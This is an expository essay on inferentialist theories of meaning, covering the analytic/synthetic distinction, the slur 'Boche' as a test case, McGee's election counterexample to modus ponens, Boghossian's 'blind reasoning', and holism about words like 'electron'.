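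Putnam did accept a few analytic truths. He thought words like "bachelor" and "widow" were special because there is only one way to tell whether they apply. Fodor objected that there are always others, such as asking a man's friends whether he is a bachelor. He suggested that asking friends works only because they know whether the man is married, while checking whether he is married doesn't depend on asking them. But doctors once recognised polio by symptoms such as paralysis, and every other way of telling depended on those symptoms. "All polio cases involve paralysis" still wasn't analytic, and it is false.

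The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a clearer difference in how we respond to proposed revisions. A feminist who proposes calling unmarried women bachelors is trying to change what "bachelor" means, but a doctor who proposes a better test for polio isn't trying to change what "polio" means. Anyone who denies that there are analytic truths has to explain why these proposals seem so different.

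### Grice and Strawson's reply

The Oxford philosophers Paul Grice and Peter Strawson argued in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that Quine had asked too much of a definition. They pointed out that people who call some sentences analytic and others synthetic, meaning not analytic, largely agree about which are which, even when the sentences are new to them. These people must therefore be responding to some difference. Quine's circle shows only that we can't define "analytic" without using related words. The same seems true of "morally wrong", "blameworthy" and "breach of moral rules", but few people conclude that these expressions are meaningless.

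If we gave up synonymy, it would also make no sense to call a translation correct, because a correct translation means the same as the original. It would even be hard to make sense of asking what a sentence means, because any correct answers would let us define synonymy. Two sentences mean the same if every correct answer to that question for one is also correct for the other.

Grice and Strawson also explain the distinction without using any word from Quine's circle, as the difference between not believing a claim and not understanding it. Suppose a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic. We won't believe him, but if the child explained the theory and answered our questions about it, we would have to admit that he was right. Now suppose he says that the three-year-old is an adult, and he doesn't mean that she is mature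 for her age or has stopped growing. We won't know what he is asking us to believe, and no child he could show us would make us say that he had been right.

Grice and Strawson accept that we might stop asserting any given sentence. But we might do so either because we have discovered that it is false or because we have changed what its words mean. If people began to call married men bachelors whenever they lived alone, "bachelors are unmarried" would become false, but nobody would have learned anything new about bachelors. They allow that in science it may sometimes be pointless to ask which kind of change has happened.

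Their test seems to support Putnam's view about cats. We wouldn't believe a neighbour who said that his cat was a robot, but we would understand him, and he could convince us by opening a panel in its side. So Grice and Strawson could keep their distinction and count "cats are animals" as synthetic. We also understand someone who says that there have never been any black dogs, however obvious it is that there have. This counts against a possible Quinean reply, that we say we don't understand people whenever they deny something obvious enough.

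The test is less helpful to an inferentialist because it relies on speakers who already know what the words mean. She wants to identify the inferences that gave the words those meanings.

Experiments can test the claim that people agree about such cases. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that Asian and Western students differed about whether people have knowledge in cases like Ada's stopped clock. Later attempts to repeat this result mostly failed. Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that people's judgements about whether someone acted intentionally depended on whether the action was morally bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such experiments show that finding out what a word means is harder than philosophers assumed. But the participants judged cases rather than separating sentences like "vixens are female" from sentences like "vixens are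 shy", so their answers are only indirect evidence about Grice and Strawson's claim.

### Does the theory need analytic inferences?

Fodor and Lepore used Quine's conclusion against inferentialism in their 1992 book. Their argument has three premises:

1. If inferential-role semantics is true, some inferences are meaning-constitutive.
2. Every meaning-constitutive inference is analytic.
3. There are no analytic inferences.

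It follows that inferential-role semantics is false. They also thought that inferentialists needed analytic inferences to explain how word meanings combine, so *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (1993) describes their case as an "inconsistent triad" of inferential-role semantics, compositionality and the rejection of the analytic/synthetic distinction.

Boghossian replies that the third premise would refute every theory of meaning, including Fodor's own. If words have definite meanings, there must be a fact about whether "vixen" and "female fox" mean the same. If they do, we can replace "vixen" with "female fox" in "she is a vixen, so she is a female fox" and get "she is a female fox, so she is a female fox", which is valid by logic alone. That makes the original inference analytic by Frege's standard. To avoid this result, someone who believes in meanings would have to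 say that no two expressions mean the same, which is hard to believe.

Fodor and Lepore sometimes attribute a weaker conclusion to Quine, that we can't identify analytic inferences by whether we accept them independently of experience. An inferentialist could accept this and look for another way to identify them, and Boghossian finds no argument in Fodor and Lepore's book that the search must fail.

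He also rejects the second premise. If the inference from "red" to "not blue" is constitutive of the meaning of "red", a speaker has to treat it as valid in order to mean red by the word, but it doesn't follow that the inference is valid. "Tonk" is an example, at least for anyone who thinks it has a meaning, because people who use it must accept Prior's rules, which aren't valid.

According to Boghossian, Quine himself relied on this gap. Quine thought that a translation is probably bad if it has speakers accepting a plain contradiction, so anyone who means what we do by "and" and "not" must accept the obvious laws of logic. But he explained this by how obvious the laws are, and denied that meaning makes them true.

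Boghossian concludes that inferentialism could be right even if no inference is analytic. This conclusion helps some inferentialists more than others. On Peacocke's and Chalmers's theories, a word refers to whatever makes its meaning-constitutive inferences preserve truth, so the conclusive ones must be valid, which is close to saying that they are analytic. Chalmers can accept this because he accepts the analytic-synthetic distinction and thinks Quine's arguments against it fail. Block separates a word's role from its reference, so he could accept a constitutive inference that sometimes leads from truth to falsehood.

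The robot cats are still a problem, even if constitutive inferences needn't be valid. If the inference from "cat" to "animal" were constitutive of the meaning of "cat", people who gave it up would no longer mean cat by the word. Yet when they announced that cats were robots, they would seem to be using "cat" in the same sense as before.

### Truth and knowledge

Boghossian's *Analyticity Reconsidered* (1996) distinguishes two things philosophers have meant by "true by virtue of meaning". On the metaphysical reading, a sentence is true solely because of its meaning, not because of any facts. On the epistemic reading, understanding the sentence is enough to justify believing it.

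He rejects the metaphysical reading. A sentence is true if it means that something is so and that thing is in fact so. People settle what "Either snow is white or it isn't" expresses by giving it a meaning, but snow was already either white or not white before anyone had a sentence for it.

Boghossian defends the epistemic reading, which would explain how Ada can know that vixens are female without examining any foxes. She knows the logical truth that female foxes are female, and she knows that "vixen" means "female fox", so she can replace one expression with the other. He points out that this explanation assumes she can know both logic and facts about synonyms without relying on observation. It also doesn't cover "Whatever is red all over is not blue", because "red" has no synonym that would turn this into a truth of logic. Some critics think that no sentence could be analytic in the epistemic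 sense without also being analytic in the metaphysical one, and Boghossian (2003) replies to them in *Epistemic Analyticity*.

An inferentialist can give up the metaphysical reading without weakening her theory, since she only wants inferences to explain what words mean. But she can't use the epistemic reading to choose those inferences. It picks out what people are justified in believing because they understand a word, and her theory was supposed to explain what that understanding consists in.

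### Four ways to choose

Boghossian left open how to identify the meaning-constitutive inferences, and said that for all he knew it was impossible. Peacocke, Paul Horwich, Sellars and Chalmers have each suggested a way. Chalmers gives a good pair of test cases: the inference from "he is a bachelor" to "he is unmarried" should count as meaning-constitutive, but the inference to "he is untidy" should not.

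| Proposal | Which inferences count? | "So he is unmarried" | "So he is untidy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacocke | those a speaker finds compelling without relying on anything else she accepts | counts, because she needs no further reason | doesn't count, because it relies on what she has heard about bachelors |
| Horwich | those that explain the rest of the word's use | counts, because it explains why people check for a wedding ring | doesn't count, because people make it only after picturing an unmarried man living alone |
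| Sellars | those that would still hold under a range of suppositions | counts, because he would be unmarried even if he had a cleaner | doesn't count, because a cleaner would keep him tidy |
| Chalmers | those with certain psychological markers, such as that the speaker would never give them up | counts, because no experience would make her give it up | doesn't count, because she would give it up after meeting a tidy bachelor |

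All four proposals give the right answers here, at least for a typical speaker, but they have trouble with other speakers and other words.

Peacocke's proposal has trouble separating meaning from prejudice. If Ben grew up watching comedies about messy single men, he may find "bachelor, so untidy" immediately compelling and be unable to say why. A more serious case arose in 2001, when an Ontario court considered whether the law could limit marriage to heterosexual couples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers submitted opposing statements about whether the meaning of "marriage" settled the question. Some people no doubt found the inference from "they are married" to "they are a man and a woman" compelling, but that didn't show whether it was part of the word's meaning or just a long-standing belief about marriage.

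Horwich's proposal does better with Ben. Ben's inference to "untidy" depends on his using "bachelor" for unmarried men, and not the other way round. The proposal may also explain the case of Putnam's cats. If people's basic use of "cat" is to apply it to certain familiar creatures, that use explains why they infer "animal", and they could drop the inference without changing the basic use. It is uncertain whether this is their basic use, since people may have an innate tendency to think of animals as belonging to hidden biological kinds.

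The history of a word can also explain its use without being part of its meaning. Lobbying got its name because politicians used to meet in the lobbies of buildings, but a lobbyist can work by telephone. Georges Rey suggests asking whether the newer use would survive without the older one. "The eye of a needle" would keep its meaning even if nobody used "eye" for animals' eyes, so the older use no longer governs it. This test helps with dead metaphors, but a word like "positron" may have no small set of uses that explains all the others, because physicists can revise any part of the theory it belongs to.

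On this approach, speakers may also be unable to tell by reflection which of their inferences fix a word's meaning. This would disappoint philosophers who hoped to analyse concepts that way. But Rives (2005), in *Concepts*, defends the analytic/synthetic distinction as part of explanatory psychology, which we should accept if it helps explain how people think.

Sellars's proposal, which Murzi and Steinberger mention as a way to avoid counting every inference, still counts too many. A bachelor would be mortal whether or not he had a cleaner, a large fortune or a different job, but "bachelor, so mortal" doesn't seem to be part of what "bachelor" means. We could exclude this inference by also considering cases where the laws of nature are different. But that would also exclude "gold, so malleable", which Sellars wanted to keep, and we would again need to know which suppositions a word's meaning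 allows.

Chalmers would ideally choose the inferences that a speaker can justify without relying on experience. But whether she can do so seems to depend on what her words mean, so he looks for psychological markers that he can describe without mentioning meaning. He considers the speaker's refusal to give an inference up, a psychological version of Peacocke's test, and a distinctive feeling that might accompany such inferences. He admits that all three are imperfect, because an inference based on experience could have any of them. For example, nobody would give up the inference from "he is a bachelor" to "the earth has existed for more than five minutes", which has nothing to do with the meaning of "bachelor". The refusal test also excludes most inferences people make with "fragile", since they readily give them up when they hear about padding.

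According to Chalmers, the most serious objection to dispositional inferentialism is that it is hard to identify the right inferences without circularity, and he is far from confident that anyone can overcome this difficulty. He suggests that inferences might count toward a word's meaning to different degrees. "Bachelor, so unmarried" would then count for a great deal, "cat, so animal" perhaps for less, and "bachelor, so untidy" for almost nothing. Quine could accept that ranking but would say it measures only how reluctant we are to give up each inference.

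## "Boche" and modus ponens: understanding a word while rejecting its inferences

If making a certain inference is part of understanding a word, then people who refuse to make it don't understand the word. Slurs are a problem for this idea, since most people understand slurs they would never use.

The slur that philosophers discuss most in this connection is "Boche", which French speakers used for Germans around the First World War. Michael Dummett introduced the example in *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973). On his account, speakers apply the word to anyone who is German, and infer from it that the person is barbarous and unusually prone to cruelty. A simplified version has two rules:

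- Introduction: from "x is German", infer "x is Boche".
- Elimination: from "x is Boche", infer "x is cruel".

Dummett thought that these rules were out of harmony. They let speakers infer "Klaus is cruel" from "Klaus is German" in two steps, by way of "Klaus is a Boche". Neither the premise nor the conclusion contains "Boche", yet speakers could not make this inference before they had the word, so it fails the test of conservative extension that "tonk" also failed.

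Robert Brandom replies that useful new concepts fail this test too. One of his examples, which Mühlebach (2021) discusses in *Neopragmatist Inferentialism and the Meaning of Derogatory Terms*, is "gravity", from which physicists drew new conclusions after Einstein. So Brandom judges "Boche" by whether its inference is "one that ought to be endorsed", not by whether the inference is new. It shouldn't be endorsed, because being German is no reason to think somebody is cruel.

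On Brandom's answer, critics of the word can't say that there are no Boches, because by the introduction rule that would mean there are no Germans. Nor can they say that the Boches are not cruel, because using the word commits them to the opposite. They can only refuse to use it. Oscar Wilde did something similar in court when a barrister pressed him about blasphemy and he answered that "blasphemous" was not a word of his.

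Mühlebach thinks that Dummett and Brandom both have the introduction rule for "Boche" wrong. French speakers during the war knew that the word was an insult, and what kind. On her version of the rule, they may apply it only to someone they already take to be German and likely to be cruel. The introduction and elimination rules are then in harmony, and a speaker who calls every German a Boche must already believe that all Germans are likely to be cruel. Her version also works better for insults like "arsehole", which nobody could apply on neutral grounds such as nationality.

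### Understanding an insult

In *Blind Reasoning* (2003), a two-part paper with Timothy Williamson, Paul Boghossian said that a person plausibly has the concept Boche if and only if she is willing to infer by Dummett's two rules. Williamson replied in his part that people who reject such inferences can still have the concept, because they understand a word for it. He and Boghossian, for example, would not infer that Klaus is cruel, yet both find xenophobic abuse offensive "because we understand it, not because we fail to do so".

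McCullagh (2011), in *How to Use a Concept You Reject*, sets out the objection in steps:

1. Some people who reject the rules understand what xenophobes say with "Boche".
2. Anyone who understands this can have thoughts that contain the concept, such as the thought that John called Klaus a Boche.
3. Anyone who can have such thoughts has the concept.
4. So some people who reject the rules have the concept.

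In *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives*, Williamson (2003) bases his own explanation of slurs on Frege's distinction between a word's contribution to truth conditions and its tone. On this account, "Boche" and "German" differ only in tone, much as "cur" and "dog" do, so Klaus need not be cruel for "Klaus is Boche" to be true. Eva Picardi, whose arguments Penco (2018) reconstructs in *Refusing to Endorse*, thought this kind of account separates description and expression too sharply.

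An inferentialist could borrow from Williamson. According to McCullagh, Whiting (2008) points out in *Conservatives and racists* that she can give "Boche" the same inferential role as "German" and explain the contempt in some other way. This answers the objection, but McCullagh notes that it also gives up what inferentialists had said about one of their favourite examples.

McCullagh accepts Williamson's argument and looks for a weaker claim that survives it. Someone who says "Klaus is a Boche" uses the concept directly, while someone who says "John thinks that Klaus is a Boche" uses it to report what John thinks. Dummett's rules cover only sentences of the form "x is Boche". This supports the claim that people must accept the rules to use the concept directly, but not that they must accept them to report John's opinion. Reporting his opinion may require other inferences, such as the one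 from "John thinks that Klaus is a Boche" to "John thinks that Klaus is cruel", which Williamson and Boghossian can both make.

On McCullagh's view, Ada can know exactly what John believes about Klaus but can't believe it herself unless she first accepts the rules. He therefore has to deny the usual assumption that anyone who can think that John believes something could also believe it, if only by mistake. This seems about right for slurs, since Ada won't answer yes or no if someone asks her whether Klaus is a Boche.

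Mühlebach answers Williamson that an inference can be correct by the norms that govern a word in some community and still be false or immoral. Understanding the word requires knowing which inferences those norms license, whereas using it also means endorsing them. Ada therefore understands "Boche" if she knows that John has committed himself to the claim that Klaus is cruel, even though she thinks he has no right to make it.

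Understanding of this kind comes in degrees. Jennifer Hornsby objected that people pick up racist words easily, although it might take a historian to uncover everything such a word commits its users to. Mühlebach replies that speakers can be committed to things they haven't worked out. If a boy's friends realise that he is insulting Germans but don't know that the insult concerns cruelty and not, say, appearance, they understand the word, but only poorly.

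Her reply suits normative versions of inferentialism. A dispositional theorist can't use it as easily, because Ada isn't disposed to infer that Klaus is cruel. The reply also can't fully explain understanding. To know what "Boche" licenses, Ada needs the concepts German and cruel, and she has to be able to reason with them herself. If she understood every word only by knowing what other people infer from it, she could never draw a conclusion of her own.

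### Experts who dissent

Williamson's other examples are harder to answer than "Boche" because they concern people who keep using the words in question, whereas people who reject "Boche" don't apply it to anyone. In *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, Wikforss describes his target as the claim that understanding certain sentences requires accepting them. On this view, anyone who understands "Every vixen is a female fox" must assent to it, or at least be disposed to.

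To refute a claim of this kind, Williamson imagines a fluent speaker who accepted the sentence for years and then came to reject it for theoretical reasons. Her reasons may be bad, but Williamson says "the last thing our expert needs is a language lesson," since she talks to other people about foxes as easily as before and can explain why she disagrees with them.

Smokrovic lists three of his cases, the first two of which are imaginary. Peter believes that "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F, as logicians traditionally assumed. He also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes, so he concludes that "Every vixen is a female fox" is false.

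Stephen has unusual views about vagueness. He thinks that if an animal is a borderline case of a vixen, perhaps a remote ancestor of modern foxes, then "it is a vixen" is neither true nor false. In his logic, the same goes for "if it is a vixen, then it is a female fox". He therefore won't accept "Every vixen is a female fox" as true, since it covers this animal too.

Both men still know what "vixen" means. They would say the same about "Every vixen is a vixen", which is as clear a logical truth as any. Boghossian explained Ada's knowledge that vixens are female by her knowledge of a logical truth about female foxes. Peter's case is awkward for this explanation because he understands that logical truth and still rejects it.

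These cases are weaker evidence against inferentialism about "vixen", because Peter and Stephen reject a sentence but not the corresponding inference. If Peter became convinced that the animal in front of him was a vixen, he would conclude that it was a female fox. Stephen can also accept this inference, since whenever "it is a vixen" is true, so is "it is a female fox". Their disagreement with other people is about "every" and "if". To refute inferentialism about those words, Williamson needs someone who rejects one of their basic rules, and his third case is a real logician who did.

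### McGee's election

Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer B from A together with "if A, then B". It is the elimination rule for "if", and it is among the strongest candidates for a rule that is part of a word's meaning. McGee (1985) argued in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens* that the rule sometimes fails.

His best-known example is the American presidential election of 1980. Just before the vote, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. John Anderson, whom McGee counts as the other Republican in the race, was a distant third. Consider this argument:

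1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe both premises. The first was certain, because there were only two Republicans, and the second was very likely, because Reagan was so far ahead. But they had no reason to believe the conclusion, since if Reagan lost, the winner would almost certainly be Carter.

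Suppose that Reagan had a 90 per cent chance of winning, Carter 9 per cent and Anderson 1 per cent. A Republican then had a 91 per cent chance of winning. But Reagan lost in 10 cases out of 100, and Anderson won in one of those 10. Given that Reagan didn't win, the chance that Anderson did was therefore 10 per cent.

In another of McGee's examples, an animal that looks like a large fish is struggling in a distant fisherman's net. If it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. Yet McGee doesn't conclude that if it has lungs, it is a lungfish, because lungfish are rare and an animal with lungs is more likely to be a porpoise.

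One way to defend modus ponens is to treat "if" as the sign ⊃ from Carnap's definition of "soluble". Since Reagan did win, "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" then comes out true, because its "if" part is false. McGee replies that nobody who had seen the polls would have believed it. He also showed that it is hard to keep modus ponens without this treatment of "if". People normally take "if A and B, then C" to imply "if A, then if B, then C", a principle called exportation. An argument adapted from his proof shows how the two rules work together:

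1. If Reagan or Anderson wins, and Reagan doesn't, then Anderson wins. (by logic alone)
2. If Reagan or Anderson wins, then if Reagan doesn't, Anderson wins. (from 1, by exportation)
3. Reagan or Anderson will win. (because Reagan will)
4. If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson wins. (from 2 and 3, by modus ponens)

Anyone who accepts both rules must therefore accept the last line merely because Reagan will win. Robert Stalnaker's theory of "would" conditionals keeps modus ponens and gives up exportation. McGee objects that the theory absurdly implies that if Reagan hadn't won, then if a Republican had won, it would have been Reagan.

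Philosophers still disagree about whether McGee's examples are genuine counterexamples to modus ponens. Williamson's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because McGee understands "if" whether he is right or wrong. It would be absurd to explain McGee's paper by saying that he hadn't quite learned the word.

An inferentialist can weaken the claim and say that understanding "if" requires accepting modus ponens only for simple conditionals. McGee meets this requirement, because his examples all contain one "if" inside another and he saw no reason to doubt the rule in simple cases. Williamson would then ask us to imagine a logician who rejects some simple cases too. It is less obvious whether she understands "if", because she is imaginary and her use of the word would be much stranger than McGee's.

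### Does the expert still feel the pull?

An expert might keep her disposition to make an inference while her theory prevents her from acting on it, just as a packed glass is still fragile even though it won't break when dropped. Williamson, quoted in Boghossian's (2020) *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, compares this to a prisoner who would hit out if he weren't handcuffed. Williamson accepts that such cases exist, but says that the expert could gradually lose even the disposition, since people lose habits all the time.

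Boghossian answers with an expert called Vanna who comes to reject the inference from "A and B" to A. At first she thinks it leads to trouble in quantum mechanics. She still sees why people infer "Mary ate the apple" from "Mary ate the apple and the pear", and finds the inference hard to resist when she considers it on its own. In Peacocke's terms, it is still primitively compelling for her, although she rejects it all things considered. Boghossian holds that this is enough for her to understand "and".

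Later, Vanna stops feeling any pull to make the inference and says she has no idea why anyone makes it, unless society has indoctrinated them. Boghossian doubts that she still has our concept. He thinks it would not insult her to say so, just as it doesn't insult Einstein to say that "simultaneous" expresses a different concept in his theory than it did before.

Williamson points out that Vanna still remembers what the inference felt like, expects other people to make it, and can discuss it with them. She sees herself as having struggled free of a common fallacy or of the prejudices she grew up with. Boghossian replies that this assumes her thoughts still contain the concept, which is what they disagree about. He suggests testing the case without the expertise, using a child who is learning "and" for the first time. If the child is told that Mary ate the apple and the pear, the child never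 sees any reason to think that she ate the apple. Few people would say that the child had mastered the word.

The child is a good test of whether expertise is distracting us, but she isn't quite like Vanna, who used "and" normally for years and remembers how. Perhaps a person needs to find the inference compelling to learn the word, but not to continue understanding it.

Boghossian's reply works well for Peter, who would call vixens female foxes if he set aside his conspiracy theory. It works less well for McGee, because ordinary people who have never heard of his theory also refuse to conclude that Anderson will win if Reagan doesn't. It doesn't help with "Boche", since Williamson has no suppressed urge to infer that Germans are cruel.

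### Having a concept and mastering it

Another reply is that people can have a concept without mastering it, and that inferentialism describes only mastery. Boghossian uses this distinction against an example by Paolo Casalegno, in which a woman called Mary has a cognitive disability that prevents her from making any inferences. But she can describe what she sees, and says things like "The box is red and the book is blue" when they are true. Casalegno thinks she knows what "and" means.

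Boghossian replies that someone who can't infer has hardly mastered logic. He also doubts that the example works for other logical words, because it is hard to see how describing a scene could show that Mary understands "if". Even if her descriptions are enough to show that she understands "and", she still needs some ability to use the word. In the terms Sellars used for "red", she can make entry moves, so a theory that counts these as part of a word's role could say that she has mastered part of the role of "and".

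Peacocke allows people to have beliefs involving a concept they haven't fully mastered, as long as they defer to others who have, as Burge's patient does with "arthritis". This is a reasonable answer to Mary's case but a poor one to McGee's, because McGee isn't deferring to anyone, and logicians might defer to him. Pedriali says in *Solvitur Ambulando* that distinguishing mastery of a concept from merely having beliefs involving it doesn't meet the main objection, because we still have to explain what the experts' own understanding consists in.

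### Taking part in a practice

Williamson thinks people understand a word by taking part in the practice of using it. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he says that a speaker can make up for unorthodox views on one point by being orthodox on others, by predicting how other people will react, and by letting public standards decide whether what she says is correct. On his view, no single inference is required, and two people can understand the same word without sharing a belief that gives them that understanding.

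An inferentialist can accept much of this, because Williamson aims his cases at her thesis about understanding, not her thesis about what determines meaning. Perhaps "if" means what it does because most speakers reason by modus ponens, and a few dissenters can use the word with that meaning because they are using everyone else's word. This reply is harder for Dummett to give, because he thought neither thesis could be true without the other. It is also harder for anyone who explains a person's concepts by her own dispositions, since the reply relies on what other people do.

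There must also be some limit to how many inferences a speaker can reject while still understanding a word. If Ada rejected every inference with "if", and couldn't predict which ones other people would accept, nobody would think that she understood the word. Wikforss agrees with Williamson that understanding a word doesn't require accepting any particular sentence, but criticises him for concluding that it places no constraints on belief. Rattan and Wikforss similarly argue in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* that his objections defeat only the most demanding accounts of understanding. An inferentialist could say that a speaker must make enough of the usual inferences, without having to make any particular one.

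Boghossian considers a version of this on which there is more than one way to master a concept. Williamson objects that this version wouldn't serve Boghossian's purpose, which is to explain why people are entitled to reason at all. If no particular inference is necessary for having the concept, then having the concept can't justify any particular inference. Boghossian suggests in reply that each person's justification might depend on the way she came to master the concept.

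### Reasoning blindly

Suppose Boghossian reads in a concert schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees from his calendar that it is the 20th, so he concludes that she is playing there today. In *Blind Reasoning*, he asks what justifies this use of modus ponens.

The validity of an inference can't be enough to entitle someone to make it. Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ if x, y and z are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number above 2. So inferring this about four such numbers can't lead from truth to falsehood. But before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, someone who simply jumped to that conclusion would have had no right to it.

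Requiring Boghossian to know that his inference is valid doesn't work either. He would presumably reason that all inferences by modus ponens are valid, that this is one of them, and that it is therefore valid. Applying the general claim to this case takes another step of modus ponens, so he would already have to be justified in using the rule. Lewis Carroll's tortoise exploited a similar regress.

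Boghossian concludes that some reasoning must be blind but blameless, meaning that people are justified in it without being able to give anything in its support. This is possible, he says, because accepting modus ponens is a condition of having the concept "if". Until someone accepts the rule, she can't have any thoughts containing "if", so she can't gather evidence for the rule before using it. She therefore can't be at fault for lacking that evidence.

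As a general principle, this would justify too much. If people were always justified in accepting the inferences that having a concept requires, someone could become entitled to think Germans cruel by acquiring the concept Boche. Peacocke would exclude "Boche" because he holds that a genuine concept needs a referent that makes its rules preserve truth. "Boche" has no such referent, since it would have to apply to all Germans but only to cruel people, and not all Germans are cruel. Boghossian objects that xenophobes who use the word do seem to express complete thoughts.

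He also describes a concept with rules that may well preserve truth but still don't justify anything. A confused theorist thinks that water consists of some further stuff, which in turn consists of H₂O. He calls it "aqua" and adopts these rules:

- From "x is water", infer "x is aqua".
- From "x is aqua", infer "x is H₂O".

Together they lead from "x is water" to "x is H₂O", which is true, but nobody can establish what water is made of by inventing a word.

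Boghossian calls such concepts defective. Nobody can have the concept aqua without believing that aqua exists, so the concept leaves no room for disagreement about whether it does. To have the concept neutrino, however, a person has to accept only that if anything fits the physicists' theory, neutrinos do, and someone who doubts the theory can accept this. Boghossian thinks we should use a cautious version like this when one is available. The most basic logical words don't have one, because a cautious version of "if" would have to begin with "if", so we can't be blamed for using the ordinary version.

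This is a clever way to separate "if" from "aqua", but it isn't clear that it singles out "if". Someone who began with "and" and "not" could express a kind of conditional by denying "A and not B". Boghossian admits that he has no full account of which logical words must come first, but thinks it is enough that some must.

In *Meaning and Justification*, Schechter and Enoch argue that facts about meaning or concepts can't fundamentally explain why we are justified in using modus ponens. One reason for doubt is that someone can be unable to avoid a rule without having reason to trust it. A person who could think only by a bad rule might be blameless for using it, but her conclusions would be no more likely to be true. In his paper, Boghossian discusses only blamelessness and leaves open whether an inference must also be valid to justify its conclusion.

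McGee raises a different difficulty, since he has the concept "if" but rejects modus ponens as a general rule. Boghossian can no longer say that having the concept requires accepting every instance of the rule. He can still say that it requires finding simple instances compelling, such as the argument about Argerich, which has only one "if". Boghossian's explanation would then justify most everyday reasoning with "if", but it couldn't settle whether McGee is right about the election.

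Boghossian has since given an important role to intuitions, states in which something simply seems true to a thinker. Wright (2023), in *On the status and sources of the a priori*, calls this his "intuitionistic turn" (unrelated to intuitionistic logic). Williamson objects that a person might directly intuit that she should refuse an invitation to Donald Trump's birthday party, which she could hardly know without experience. Boghossian's turn is also surprising because he had dismissed rational insight in *Blind Reasoning* as "a notion that no-one has been able to render respectable". If intuitions justify basic inferences, an inferentialist theory of "if" might explain what the word means without explaining why we are justified in reasoning with it.

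## "Electron": can people with different beliefs mean the same thing?

Inferentialists who count every inference a person draws with a word as part of its meaning can easily answer Williamson's examples of dissenting experts. Murzi and Steinberger point out that these inferentialists expect each person's inferences to differ a little from everyone else's, so they can accept that Vann McGee understands "if" as well as his critics do. But on this view, McGee and his critics may mean different things by "if".

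*Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges* (Brandom, 2007) illustrates the problem with Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus and thought that electrons orbit it. Physicists now deny that electrons have fixed positions and orbits, so it seems obvious that they disagree with him. But if Rutherford's other beliefs gave his word "electron" a different meaning, then physicists who now say that electrons don't orbit the nucleus aren't denying what he believed.

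Whiting (2008) notes in *Meaning Holism and De Re Ascription* that the problem also arises within one person's life. If Rutherford had changed his mind about orbits, he could not have rejected the same claim he used to accept.

### The argument in steps

In *Brandom's Burdens*, Fodor and Lepore (2001) ask which inferences give a word its meaning, and complain that Brandom doesn't say. The argument behind their question goes roughly like this:

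1. Some of the inferences involving a word fix its meaning.
2. No principled line divides these inferences from the rest.
3. So all the inferences involving a word help to fix its meaning.
4. No two people make all the same inferences with a word, because no two people have all the same beliefs.
5. So no two people mean the same thing by any word.

Step 3 leads to holism, because the inferences connect each word with others, and those with others again, until they take in the whole language. The main parties respond to the argument in different places:

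| Who | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor and Lepore | reject step 1 | words get their meanings from links with the world |
| Peacocke, Horwich and Chalmers | reject step 2 | there is a line, though they disagree about where |
| Brandom | rejects step 5 | people who make different inferences can still be subject to the same norms |
| Harman and Block | accept step 5, but think it harmless | similar meanings are enough |
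| Quine | accepts step 5, but thinks it harmless | people can talk about the same things without meaning the same |

The move from step 2 to step 3 is also doubtful. No principled line divides small crowds from large ones, but it doesn't follow that all crowds are large. Perhaps inferences count toward meaning to different degrees, as Chalmers suggests, and Rutherford shared the ones that count most. In that case he meant nearly the same thing by "electron" as we do, and we still need to know whether that is enough.

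Sellars's way of choosing which inferences fix a word's meaning is not much help with "electron". As Brandom explains it, they are the inferences that reflect laws of nature, such as the one from "it is copper" to "it melts at about 1,084 degrees". But Rutherford and his successors disagree about the laws. Brandom thinks Sellars's approach is workable, and accepts that it implies every newly discovered law changes scientists' concepts.

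### Is similar meaning enough?

Brigandt (2004), in *Conceptual Role Semantics, the Theory Theory, and Conceptual Change*, develops Harman and Block's reply by distinguishing what an individual scientist means by a word from a shared concept. The individual's meaning depends on all the inferences and explanations in which she uses the word, so it probably differs from anyone else's. A shared concept is a cluster of similar individual meanings.

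Both levels help explain what people do. Two biologists may run different experiments because they think of genes differently. But a few shared beliefs, such as that flies can fly, are enough to explain how a layman and a fly geneticist both manage to catch a fly.

To see how we might measure similarity, suppose that Rutherford accepts eight inferences from "x is an electron" and a physics student today accepts ten:

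| Who accepts them | Inferences from "x is an electron" |
|---|---|
| Both (6) | x has a negative charge; is much lighter than a hydrogen atom; repels other electrons; creates a magnetic field when it moves; is smaller than an atom; can leave its atom |
| Only Rutherford (2) | x always has an exact position; follows an orbit when it is in an atom |
| Only the student (4) | x has spin; can behave like a wave; can't share its exact state with another electron; has an antiparticle, the positron |

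There are 8 + 10 − 6 = 12 different inferences here. Rutherford and the student share 6 of the 12, so the overlap is a half. Someone might set a threshold of, say, 40 per cent and conclude that they have the same concept.

Whiting repeats an objection from Fodor and Lepore's book *Holism*. To count the first inference as shared, we have to assume that Rutherford and the student mean the same by "negative charge". But they also have different beliefs about charge, so by the argument above they mean different things by that phrase too. The same goes for "atom" and "magnetic field". If so, they share none of the 18 inferences. Similarity was supposed to replace sameness of meaning, but we can't count the shared inferences without assuming that other words have the same meaning.

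Counting shared beliefs can also give the wrong answer, as an example in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) shows. Suppose two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them thinks rocks are more animate than turtles and as abstract as numbers. They share three beliefs out of five, or 60 per cent. By this measure, their concepts of a rock are more alike than Rutherford's and the student's concepts of an electron, which is hard to believe. We could give the strange beliefs more weight, but then we would have to decide which beliefs matter most to a concept, which is much the same problem as finding the line in step 2.

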